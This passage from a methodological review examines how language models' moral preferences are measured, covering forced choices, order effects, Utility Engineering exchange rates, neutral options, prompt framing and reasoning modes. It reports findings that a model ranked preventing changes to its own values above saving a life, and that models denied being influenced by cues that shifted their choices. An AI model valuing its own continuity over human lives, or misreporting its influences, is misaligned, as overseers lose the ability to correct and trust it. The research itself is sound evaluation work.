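A model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.2 can show different pulls on two dilemmas even though it is equally susceptible in both. When its ratings are tied, θ is 0, so p₊ is σ(1) = 0.73, p₋ is σ(−1) = 0.27, and the pull is 0.46. When it clearly favours one course, with θ = 0.8, the probabilities are σ(5) = 0.99 and σ(3) = 0.95, and the pull is only 0.04.

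Three models in Huang's data showed a small pull for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no effect of the word (m = −0.03, interval −0.12 to 0.09), which is decent evidence of low susceptibility. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas, and according to the formula, its small overall pull reflects opposing pulls that the other, settled dilemmas conceal. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the test could barely measure its susceptibility. A tester who finds no bias should therefore report how many items were near a tie for that model.

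The formula describes averages better than individual items. Huang fitted it to Claude Haiku 4.5 and used it to predict the pulls on ten new dilemmas before looking at the model's choices. It predicted an average word pull of −0.44 and an average position pull of −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. But the correlation between predicted and observed pulls for individual dilemmas was only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position. For position, reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have been more accurate.

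### Ratings and free-text answers

One remedy is to measure preference with ratings. The rated stance varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions, while the yes-or-no pulls reached 0.9. Ratings can also reveal real disagreement between models. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the rule-breaking course at 0.99, near the top of the scale, while the other frontier models averaged −0.67. Its reasons supported the rating, and it chose the same course when it answered in its own words. But on average, the form of the question, rather than chance, still caused about 90% of the variation in ratings between versions, so testers need several versions here too.

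The other remedy is to remove the options from the answer. The model reads the story and writes in its own words what it would do, and a second model classifies the answer as choosing to break the rule, choosing to follow it or making no clear commitment. Huang collected 23,035 such answers from 21 configurations and had judges from two model families classify them. Both judges found a clear commitment in 97.5% of the answers, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge found a clear commitment and the other did not.

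Huang also classified 120 difficult answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges almost always agreed with Huang about which course the model had chosen, but they agreed only 88% and 78% of the time about whether it had chosen at all. Answers with no clear commitment should therefore have their own category. Counting them as a choice would bring back some of the pressure of a forced choice.

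The stance from the free-text answers had a median correlation of 0.87 with each of the other two measures, the rated stance and the counterbalanced yes-or-no stance. This is good evidence that all three methods put the dilemmas in largely the same order. It is weaker evidence that they agree on the average stance, because the correlation would still be 0.87 if the free-text answers were shifted toward the rule-following course by the same amount in every dilemma. Comparing the average stances as well would reveal such a shift.

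The three methods also share some sources of error. The dilemmas are well known, so models may have learned what to say about them in any format. The story text never changes, so if it makes one course of action more prominent, it affects the results of all three methods. One of the judges also comes from the same company as several of the models it judged, but the two judges agreed almost perfectly, so this is a minor concern.

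## Indifference and refusal under a forced answer

A model taking a forced-choice test must reply "1" or "2" even if it finds the kick and the forgery equally bad, can't tell which is worse, thinks the answer depends on how hard the man kicked and how poor he was, or objects to ranking the acts at all. The tester records a choice in every case, whereas in a free-text answer the model could have declined to commit to either option.

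If the model replies at random, repeated sampling gives each act about 50%, which looks like no preference. But a model with no reason to choose either act may reply "1" every time, or choose the shorter sentence or the more familiar act, and the result then looks like a firm moral preference.

Removing the middle answer can also change the question. After every model in its pilot picked the balanced option, *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* switched to questions such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. A model that would advise giving away $20 has to pick an extreme, so the tester learns little about how generous its advice would be.

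### Utility Engineering

The main dispute about forced answers concerns *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to models' choices between outcomes. They sampled ten replies for each order of a pair and took the share of the 20 replies that chose x as the probability that the language model prefers x to y. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so the same outcome can seem better on one occasion than on another. The outcome with the higher draw wins:

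P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given number, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. Suppose that receiving a parrot has a mean of 0.8 and receiving a mug has a mean of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The variances add to 1, so the combined spread is also 1, and the language model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(0.8 − 0.2) = Φ(0.6) = 0.73.

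The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them. Software adjusted the means and variances until the formula's probabilities matched the observed shares as closely as possible. After a random first batch, the procedure mostly selected pairs whose estimated means were close together, because those comparisons add the most information. The language model is also closest to indifferent on these pairs, so how it handles indifference affects much of the data.

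The researchers tested coherence by checking whether the fitted utilities predicted choices in pairs left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Across the language models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, so coherence seemed to grow with capability.

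The researchers also reported that preferences became more complete with scale. They measured completeness by average confidence, the share of replies that went to the favoured outcome in each pair. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random model, which is about what 20 coin tosses per pair would give. But indifference lowers this measure, even though their definition of completeness allows a model to be indifferent between two outcomes. The test also can't show that a model finds two outcomes impossible to compare, because the model has to answer for every pair. Higher confidence therefore shows that larger models are more decisive when they have to answer, but it doesn't show whether they would choose if they could decline.

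The coherence result holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved across religions, animal species and countries. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices 94.4% of the time on average and never less than 88.9%. These were again forced choices, so the study does not show how often the models were indifferent.

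One experiment limits what utilities estimated from forced choices can mean. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred a model's work for an outcome it had ranked highly over its work for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time. Direct instructions to make an effort raised the equivalent figure to 76.8%.

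### Exchange rates between lives

The most alarming claim in *Utility Engineering* is that models value lives in different countries unequally. The researchers asked about outcomes in which N people from a country are saved from terminal illness, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of people from each that give equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Nigeria and Pakistan ranked highest, and the United Kingdom and the United States lowest. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, puts the ratio between Nigerian and American lives at roughly 20.

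An exchange rate can be large even when the preferences behind it are weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slope a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as e^(0.46/0.2) = 10 American lives. But if the combined spread is 1, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life with a probability of only Φ(0.46) = 0.68. The rate is high because the curve is shallow, and multiplying the number of lives by ten adds only 0.46 to the utility. If a were 1, the same difference in b would give an exchange rate of 1.6. A forced-choice test can therefore produce an extreme rate for a model that slightly favours one country and whose choices depend little on the number of lives. The curves in *Utility Engineering* fitted the utilities well, but a shallow curve can also fit well.

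The question can be read in more than one way. It asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model can assume its own starting point. For example, news that a hundred people were saved from a fatal illness also implies that a hundred people had it, and the model's choice may reflect both facts.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to rate every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint for every pair.

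The result shows that GPT-4o doesn't volunteer a ranking, but it could still have one. Mazeika and colleagues noted earlier that the model may deny valuing one country's people more if asked directly. A model that picks the midpoint whenever a subject is sensitive would also reach 100%. Adding pairs with an obvious answer, such as saving ten or a thousand people from the same country, would show whether the model ever picks another answer. The conclusion that the unequal values depend on the format is sound, at least for GPT-4o, but concluding that the model values all lives equally would require more evidence.

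### What order effects mean

Critics of *Utility Engineering* also noticed that models sometimes picked the same position in both orders. For those pairs, they argued, the position mattered more than the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that models express indifference this way when they have to choose. In their example, GPT-4o chose option A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000.

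Their main evidence is that utilities fitted many models' choices much better after averaging over the two orders. They also found that the order effect tended to go the same way in all of a model's low-confidence choices, towards "A" for GPT-4o and towards "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A simpler explanation fits both findings equally well. The model may have a fixed bias towards one position that decides its answer whenever its preference is weak, and averaging would cancel that bias whatever its cause.

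Huang's results are also evidence against treating every pull as a sign of indifference. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was near a tie as often as GPT-5.4-mini, yet only Sonnet had a strong pull towards the word "no". That pull was towards a word rather than a position, but the comparison shows that being near a tie doesn't by itself create a pull.

Even the car example doesn't establish indifference. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,500 to the car, because more money is better. If it instead chose "A" in both orders for every amount from $2,000 to $6,000, it would be more accurate to say that it has no settled way to compare the car with money. Averaging the two orders at $3,000 gives 50% in either case, and three amounts are too few to tell the cases apart.

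Suppose the order effect is only partial, and a model chooses x over y 95% of the time when x comes first and 35% when x comes second. The average is 65%. Since Φ(0.39) = 0.65, the Thurstonian formula with a combined spread of 1 gives x a mean 0.39 above that of y, a mild preference.

| Behaviour | x chosen when first | x chosen when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference, no order effect | 65% | 65% | 65% |
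| Worked case | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the first position has the same effect on both options, the average preserves the direction of the preference but not its strength. On the scale of the formula, 95% corresponds to 1.64 and 35% to −0.39. If the effects of preference and position add on that scale, the preference alone is the midpoint, 0.63, and the model would choose x 74% of the time without the position effect. Alternatively, the model may answer by position in 60% of its replies and by content in the other 40%. It would then choose x in 0.35/0.40 = 88% of the content-based replies. The average of 65% is consistent with both accounts, and with a model that ignores order.

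The more often position decides the answer, the weaker the average preference appears. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which analyses models' choices between texts, found that position decided between 8% and 84% of items depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Because every pair appeared in both orders, position effects pushed the results towards 50%.

Order still affects recent models' answers. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra gave different answers in the two orders for 12% to 19% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 28% to 45%, depending on the condition. Some of Terra's changes may be due to chance, since it ran at its default sampling setting.

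A tester can estimate a model's bias toward one label instead of averaging it out. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds a constant to its choice formula to account for any average advantage of the option labelled "A". One constant is enough only if the bias is similar across pairs of options.

### Allowing models to decline

Testers can find out how much they miss by forcing an answer if they also run the test with other answers allowed. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, did this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. They measured stated preferences by asking in the abstract which of two values the model ranks higher, and revealed preferences with 3,000 concrete dilemmas in which each action favours some values over others. They ran both tests as a forced choice, and again with two extra answers, "Equal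 Preference" and "Depends".

When models could give a neutral answer, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of their answers to the abstract questions, depending on the model. Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends", and Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases. In the concrete dilemmas, small Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still usually picked a side.

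The researchers then ranked the 16 values in each condition, excluding neutral answers, and measured the rank correlation between the stated and revealed rankings. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when both parts were forced. It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. When both parts allowed them, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

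Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to neutral answers filtering out comparisons in which the model has only a weak preference, leaving a ranking based on strong ones. This is plausible, but the filter may also distort the ranking. A value's score is its win rate over the comparisons in which the model chose one of the two values, and each value may have been compared with a different set of others. A value compared only with unpopular ones will rank too high.

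The fall to zero is weak evidence that models act against their stated values, because few decisive answers remained. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and linking them all into one ranking takes at least 15 decisive comparisons. If each pair came up once and 90% of the answers were neutral, only 12 decisive answers would remain. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers, but that cutoff would keep a model at 90%, which would have too few decisive answers to rank all the values.

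*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that adding a neutral option rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than five percentage points. When models picked a side, they favoured much the same options as when they had to choose. The study also found that how often a model gave neutral answers was a poor guide to how biased it was. A model that usually abstains may be strongly biased when it does answer.

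A model may also fail to use a neutral option when it should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models a description of someone's preferences that left two bundles of goods incomparable, so the right answer was "can't decide". The models almost never gave that answer, although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer. The questions were about somebody else's preferences, but the results show that a low rate of abstention isn't proof of a real preference.

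### Two options, three or six

A test can enlarge the set of options by adding neutral answers or more acts. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,079 everyday dilemmas with six possible actions each. Every action expresses care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty, the principles that people's moral judgements rest on according to moral foundations theory in psychology. The team asked models whether they agreed with one action, and had them choose between two, three or all six, with the options in random order.

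Most models chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty, but some preferences changed with the number of options. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action over others but agreed with it comparatively often when it was presented alone. Llama 3 70B often chose the authority action from a larger set but rejected it when it was presented alone.

Jotautaitė and colleagues call this a lack of consistency, which is too strong for GPT-4o's pattern. Someone can approve of respecting a sacred place and still think that caring for an injured person matters more. Llama's pattern is harder to defend, because it picked as the best of several actions one it wouldn't endorse. That would make sense only if the model treated all the actions as bad and picked the least bad. Answers to single-option questions are also subject to the bias towards "yes" or "no" that Huang measured, so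 the switch may have little to do with authority.

Adding options can also give the model a better answer. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds a compromise and a reframed alternative to dilemmas that originally had two options. If a model would choose the compromise, its pick between the original two shows only which of them it considers the next best.

### When to offer a way out

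Whether to allow abstention depends on what the tester wants to claim. A forced choice suits a claim about what a model would do when it can't avoid choosing, as when a driverless car can't brake in time and has to hit someone, or a hospital has one free bed and has to give it to one patient. To claim that a model thinks one act is morally worse than another, the tester should offer a neutral answer, because thinking the acts equally bad is a legitimate view.

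Running both versions on the same items is better still. Suppose the tester asks the dog and pension question 100 times with extra answers. The model replies "equally bad" 50 times, "it depends" 20 times, the kick 24 times and the forgery 6 times. In the forced version, it chooses the kick 65% of the time. The tester should report all of these figures. Reporting only that 80% of the decisive replies chose the kick would be misleading, because only 30 of the 100 replies were decisive.

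Testers should also record "equally bad", "it depends" and refusals separately, since each calls for a different follow-up. After "equally bad", the tester can make one act slightly worse, for example by having the man kick the dog twice. A model that really finds the original acts equal should now choose the kicking as the worse act. After "it depends", the tester can ask what it depends on and add that detail to the item. A refusal may mean only that the wording set off the model's safety training. Software that counts an unreadable reply as half a vote for each act will record a refusal as indifference.

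A test with a neutral option should include some pairs in which one act is plainly worse, to catch a model that always abstains, and some pairs of identical acts, to catch a model that never abstains. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses a related check in which the right answer is known. The prompt describes a user who is, for instance, indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. The model must then report what the description states, pick one option for the user, or pick from a menu that includes indifference. The tester should also vary the position of the neutral answer, as with any other option.

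When a model's interface or an existing dataset allows only two answers, the tester can still separate settled choices from unsettled ones by presenting the options in both orders and comparing the answers. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which has models judge competing solutions, keeps a preference only if both orders agree and otherwise picks a winner at random. A moral test doesn't need a winner, so it can record the disagreement as "undecided". In the worked case, with one reply per order, the model would choose x both times in 0.95 × 0.35 = 33% of trials and y both times in 0.05 × 0.65 = 3%. The remaining 64% would be undecided, which the average of 65% for x doesn't show.

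## Changes in the surrounding prompt

A tester can change the model's choice on the dog and pension item by changing only the text around it. For example, the prompt might open with a story about a late bus, the user might mention a personal opinion, or the question might become "Which man should I report?" The model might also reason before it answers, or choose while writing a newspaper column.

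Whether a model's choice should shift depends on whether the change to the prompt is morally relevant. If the story about the bus moves the model from the forgery to the kick, the shift is evidence against a preference between the two acts. But if the prompt adds that the kick broke the dog's leg, a model that judges the acts should become more likely to choose the kick, and a model that doesn't react has missed a morally relevant fact. GPT-4o-mini failed in a similar way when Schröder and colleagues replaced "wrongfully" with "rightfully" and its ratings hardly changed. People can disagree about whether a given change is morally relevant.

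### Irrelevant stories before a dilemma

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions. They took ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories from a database of emotional texts. In a pleasant one, you read the newspaper over breakfast; in a neutral one, you untangle an elaborate hairdo; and in an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a train station. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their usual duties.

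The word "Later" joined each story to a dilemma from Scherrer and colleagues, in which the model chose between two actions. The researchers asked every question with the actions in both orders and measured the model's probability of choosing the one that follows the moral rule at stake. The table gives the averages for dilemmas with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

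| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise that a story can shift judgments by over 30%, but that figure comes from Llama. The neutral story alone lowered Llama's score by about 20 points, so most of its drop came from having any story in the prompt. The stories average 941 characters and the dilemmas are only a sentence or two long, which may have confused a small model. The Qwen results are better evidence that the story's mood matters, because only the unpleasant stories lowered its score. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, dropped by one point.

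The stories mattered less in the ambiguous dilemmas, where Qwen lost 2.5 points and GPT-4.1 less than one. This is odd because irrelevant influences normally have the most effect on close choices. One possible explanation is that an unpleasant story pushes the model towards bad behaviour in general. In an ambiguous dilemma both actions break some rule, so this push would have no consistent direction and would partly cancel out in the average.

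The dilemmas use the question "Which of the following would you do?", and the story puts "you" in a bad mood. A model that interprets the question as asking for a prediction about a person has some reason to take the story into account. One of Qwen's reasoning traces included speculation that the user might be in a bad mood after the earlier experience. But the stories also affected verdicts on other people's acts, so this can't be the whole explanation. When asked whether 500 everyday acts were good, acceptable or wrong, Qwen gave "wrong" a probability of 12% without a story, 17% after a neutral one and 33% after an unpleasant one. GPT-4.1 gave "wrong" a higher probability after neutral stories than after unpleasant ones, so the mood of the story doesn't explain GPT-4.1's shifts.

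Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and made it larger in Gemma and Llama. Letting the models reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tried the same stories on eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with a high reasoning setting. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases rather than make a choice. They also added irrelevant details to the cases, or an unrelated chat before them. They then turned the lists into vectors and measured the similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the lists for the clean and altered versions of each case.

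Each model averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The number of features often changed, but the content stayed much the same. A model with half a billion parameters fell to the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

This is encouraging, but unrelated cases are an easy standard to beat. Comparing each list with a second list for the same clean case would show how much of the remaining difference is ordinary variation. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model producing the same generic list for everything would pass. Stable lists don't guarantee stable choices either, because a model could list the dog's pain and the dishonesty of the forgery every time but weigh them differently after a nasty story.

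### Pushing in both directions

A story about a smelly stranger doesn't favour either side in a choice between the kick and the forgery, but many real prompts do favour one side because users state their opinions. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such cues by running each question three ways: with no cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue towards option B.

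For the dog and pension item, the cue could be "I personally think the kick is worse" or "I personally think the forgery is worse". Suppose the model picks the kick 60% of the time with no cue, 80% with the cue for the kick and 50% with the cue for the forgery. Blandfort and colleagues define steerability towards an option as the change in its log-odds:

s(kick) = ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.98

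s(forgery) = ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 0.41

The model is more than twice as easy to push towards the kick as towards the other act. If a cue added a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever act it named, the two numbers would be equal, so the difference means that the cue's effect depends on which act it favours.

The audit covered five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning. In a triage task, the models chose which of two groups to save, for example three young people or five old ones. The other two tasks came from BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday dilemmas. Most of the seven types of cue were a single sentence, such as an appeal to the user's happiness, a survey result or a claim that a thoughtful assistant would favour one group. The longest was a set of three examples in which the favoured group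 was chosen despite being smaller.

The cues changed the choice rate by an average of 15.0 points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Running the uncued prompts a second time changed it by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points. In the most extreme case, one sentence changed DeepSeek's choice rate from 47% to either 2% or 95%.

That case comes from BBQ, and the researchers removed its "unknown" answer to force a choice. Many BBQ questions can't be answered from the text, so a model that has to guess may reasonably use the only hint it has. The shifts on triage are harder to excuse, though a user's wishes might matter there too if the model is acting on the user's behalf. Blandfort and colleagues say that adapting to credible evidence is fine and yielding to social pressure is not, but they don't specify where one ends and the other begins.

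The two-way design revealed asymmetries that a test without cues would miss. Of the triage conditions in which the model had no detectable preference, 44.4% were easier to push one way than the other. Such asymmetry is sometimes desirable. For example, on BBQ questions with a negative slant, models tended to link bad traits to poor people but were much easier to push away from that stereotype than further into it.

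Some cues backfired. Of the statistically significant effects on triage, 17.7% went against the cue. The reasoning traces often mention discrimination, which suggests that the model was resisting a request to favour one group. The researchers later asked the models whether anything had tried to influence them. In 78% of the significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Some of these models may have meant only that they hadn't obeyed the cue, but a tester can't establish that a model's choices are stable by asking it.

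Testing equally strong cues in opposite directions also makes mild influence easier to interpret. If a tester adds only "I personally think the kick is worse" and the model picks the kick as worse 20 percentage points more often, the change could reflect deference to users or a latent view about the kick. Testing the opposite cue as well helps to distinguish these explanations.

### "Is it permissible?" and "Should I?"

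The wording of the question can matter as much as anything said before it. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Their prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer yes or no and give the number of deaths. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test on four OpenAI models and then tried three variants of the prompt, with 100 requests for each. One put "No" before "Yes", one described the scenario instead of naming it, and one asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

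| Version of the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| "No" before "Yes" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Scenario described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| "Morally permissible" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The figures are the shares of "yes" answers, the utilitarian choice. GPT-4o said "yes" 14% of the time and "no" only 17%. In the other 69% of replies it refused or gave no clear answer, so the 14% doesn't mean that it opposed pulling the lever. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the advice-seeking "Should I". That can't be the only cause, because the version that described the dilemma also used "Should I" and got 100%. GPT-4o seems to have refused because the prompt both asked for advice and named the dilemma without describing it.

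In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it. GPT-4o never said "yes" in any version. GPT-4o-mini said "yes" 0% to 7% of the time when asked whether to push, but 92% of the time when asked whether pushing is permissible. When the prompt described the case, the two reasoning models gave utilitarian answers more often than GPT-4o (71% for o3-mini and 43% for o3), so this part of the original finding partly holds.

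Many acts are permissible but not advisable, so someone could consistently answer "no" to "Should I" and "yes" to "Is it permissible". *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) makes the general point that different answers to two wordings aren't evidence of failure if the wordings can reasonably be read differently. The difference in meaning could explain some of GPT-4o-mini's jump, although 92% support for pushing someone off a bridge is high. It doesn't explain GPT-4o's lever results, where the wording determined whether the model answered at all.

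Himmelreich also found by accident that the answers changed with the date. The same version of GPT-4o, given the same prompt with the same settings, answered "yes" 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March. OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or something else in the software around the model. A tester who runs the original prompt one week and the altered prompt the next could mistake such a change for an effect of the wording.

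Rearranging the instructions can change verdicts. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved them from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts on unedited Reddit posts changed. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, while repeating the same prompt changed about 8%. When they removed the instructions and gave the model only the post, it blamed the narrator in 9% of cases instead of 38% and mostly offered supportive advice. Another model had to classify that advice into verdicts. Two people doing the same classification agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the apparent change is classification error. They agreed 89% of the time when they only had to decide whether the narrator was at fault.

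### Instant and thinking modes

Many models now let the user switch reasoning on or off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, from May 2026, compares the two modes in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted as its verdict.

Switching modes changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each verdict. This label changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios, which is a reason not to treat it as an explanation of the verdict.

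Claude used an average of only 33 tokens for thinking, compared with 2,639 for Qwen, so its 1% is weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning. Gemini used 532 and was as stable as Claude, so the amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain the differences in stability between models.

The models disagreed on 21 scenarios when they answered instantly. With thinking on, the average number of agreeing pairs of models in these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. This rise may come from how the researcher selected the scenarios rather than from reasoning. Because the models had disagreed on all 21 in instant mode, almost any change that flipped some verdicts would have increased agreement there. The same change could only reduce agreement on the other 79, where all five models had already agreed. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement was nearly the same in both modes (0.78 and 0.79 on a scale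 where 1 is perfect).

Switching on reasoning can change a model's verdict even though it adds no moral information, so a preference measured in one mode may not hold in the other. The change isn't necessarily a fault, since people also revise hasty judgments. Blandfort and colleagues found that reasoning more than tripled the effect of the three worked examples on both triage and BBQ, apparently because models treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule. On triage, reasoning cut the effect of social pressure by about 65%. A test of whether reasoning makes a model more stable therefore has to specify the influence it should be stable against, such as worked examples or social pressure.

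### The task the model is doing

Most tests ask for a preference without any surrounding task, while most users ask models to write or do something. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same pairs of options with no task and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The task was stated in one line before the options and repeated in one line after them. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

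In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared the choices made under every pair of tasks and found significant differences in 37% of these comparisons. They also tested paraphrases and different temperatures on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found significant differences in only 10% and 5% of comparisons, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the smallest Llama the least, so greater capability didn't make the choices more stable.

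The second experiment repeated *Utility Engineering* on a smaller scale, with 50 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities they measured were stable under translation, rephrasing and unrelated text before the question, but they hadn't varied the task. Rankings were broadly similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. Some of these changes matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing a modification of its own values above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other tasks.

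Trhlik and colleagues also report that the exchange rate between two outcomes, here the ratio of their utilities, was typically 2.47 times as high in one task as in another. This figure probably overstates the instability, and the rank changes are better evidence of it. The figure divides the largest of five estimates by the smallest, which gives more than 1 even if the differences are only noise. Small changes in utilities near zero can also change the ratios greatly. If an outcome's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its exchange rate against everything else doubles, but with a combined spread of 1, its chance of beating an outcome with a utility of zero rises only from 54% to 58%.

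It isn't obvious that a model should give the same answer in every task. Someone writing a Reddit post may choose what suits Reddit, and the study can't separate a change in the model's preference from a change in its guess about what the user wants. This weakens the claim that asking the question without a task reveals the model's own view. The answers given without a task were further from the others than those of any version except Reddit, so they aren't a neutral average.

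### Deciding in advance what should matter

Testers should write down the expected effect of each change before running anything. Afterwards, it is too easy to call an unwelcome shift instability and a welcome one sensitivity. For the dog and pension item, the list might look like this:

| Change to the prompt | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| A story about a late bus | None |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | None |
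| "I think the kick is worse" / "I think the forgery is worse" | Small, and equal in both directions |
| "The kick broke the dog's leg" | Towards the kick |
| "The fund had to cut other people's pensions" | Towards the forgery |
| "Which man should I report?" | Unclear, so report it separately |

People should check the list, because relevance is partly a matter of opinion, as Shaw and colleagues admit about their own stories. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, and both found that every edit preserved the central conflict, though 6% had some other flaw, such as a change of tone. For changes that should matter, it helps to measure how far people's verdicts shift. Sauter and Schirmer found that agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to agreement on the effects of the changes. GPT-4o-mini matched people's verdicts in 65% of the original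 cases, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.28 to 0.50.

The tester then runs every version in the same session, in both orders, and repeats the unchanged prompt several times to see how much the answers vary without any change. Suppose the model picks the kick 57% to 63% of the time with the unchanged prompt, and 52% to 66% of the time across ten irrelevant changes. Suppose also that the broken leg raises the figure to 88% and the cut pensions lower it to 31%. This would be good evidence that the model mildly prefers the kick and that its preference responds to the right facts. If the irrelevant changes instead gave anything from 25% to 85%, the tester couldn't claim that the model prefers either answer. As with paraphrases, the tester should publish the spread as well as the average.

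### People are unstable too

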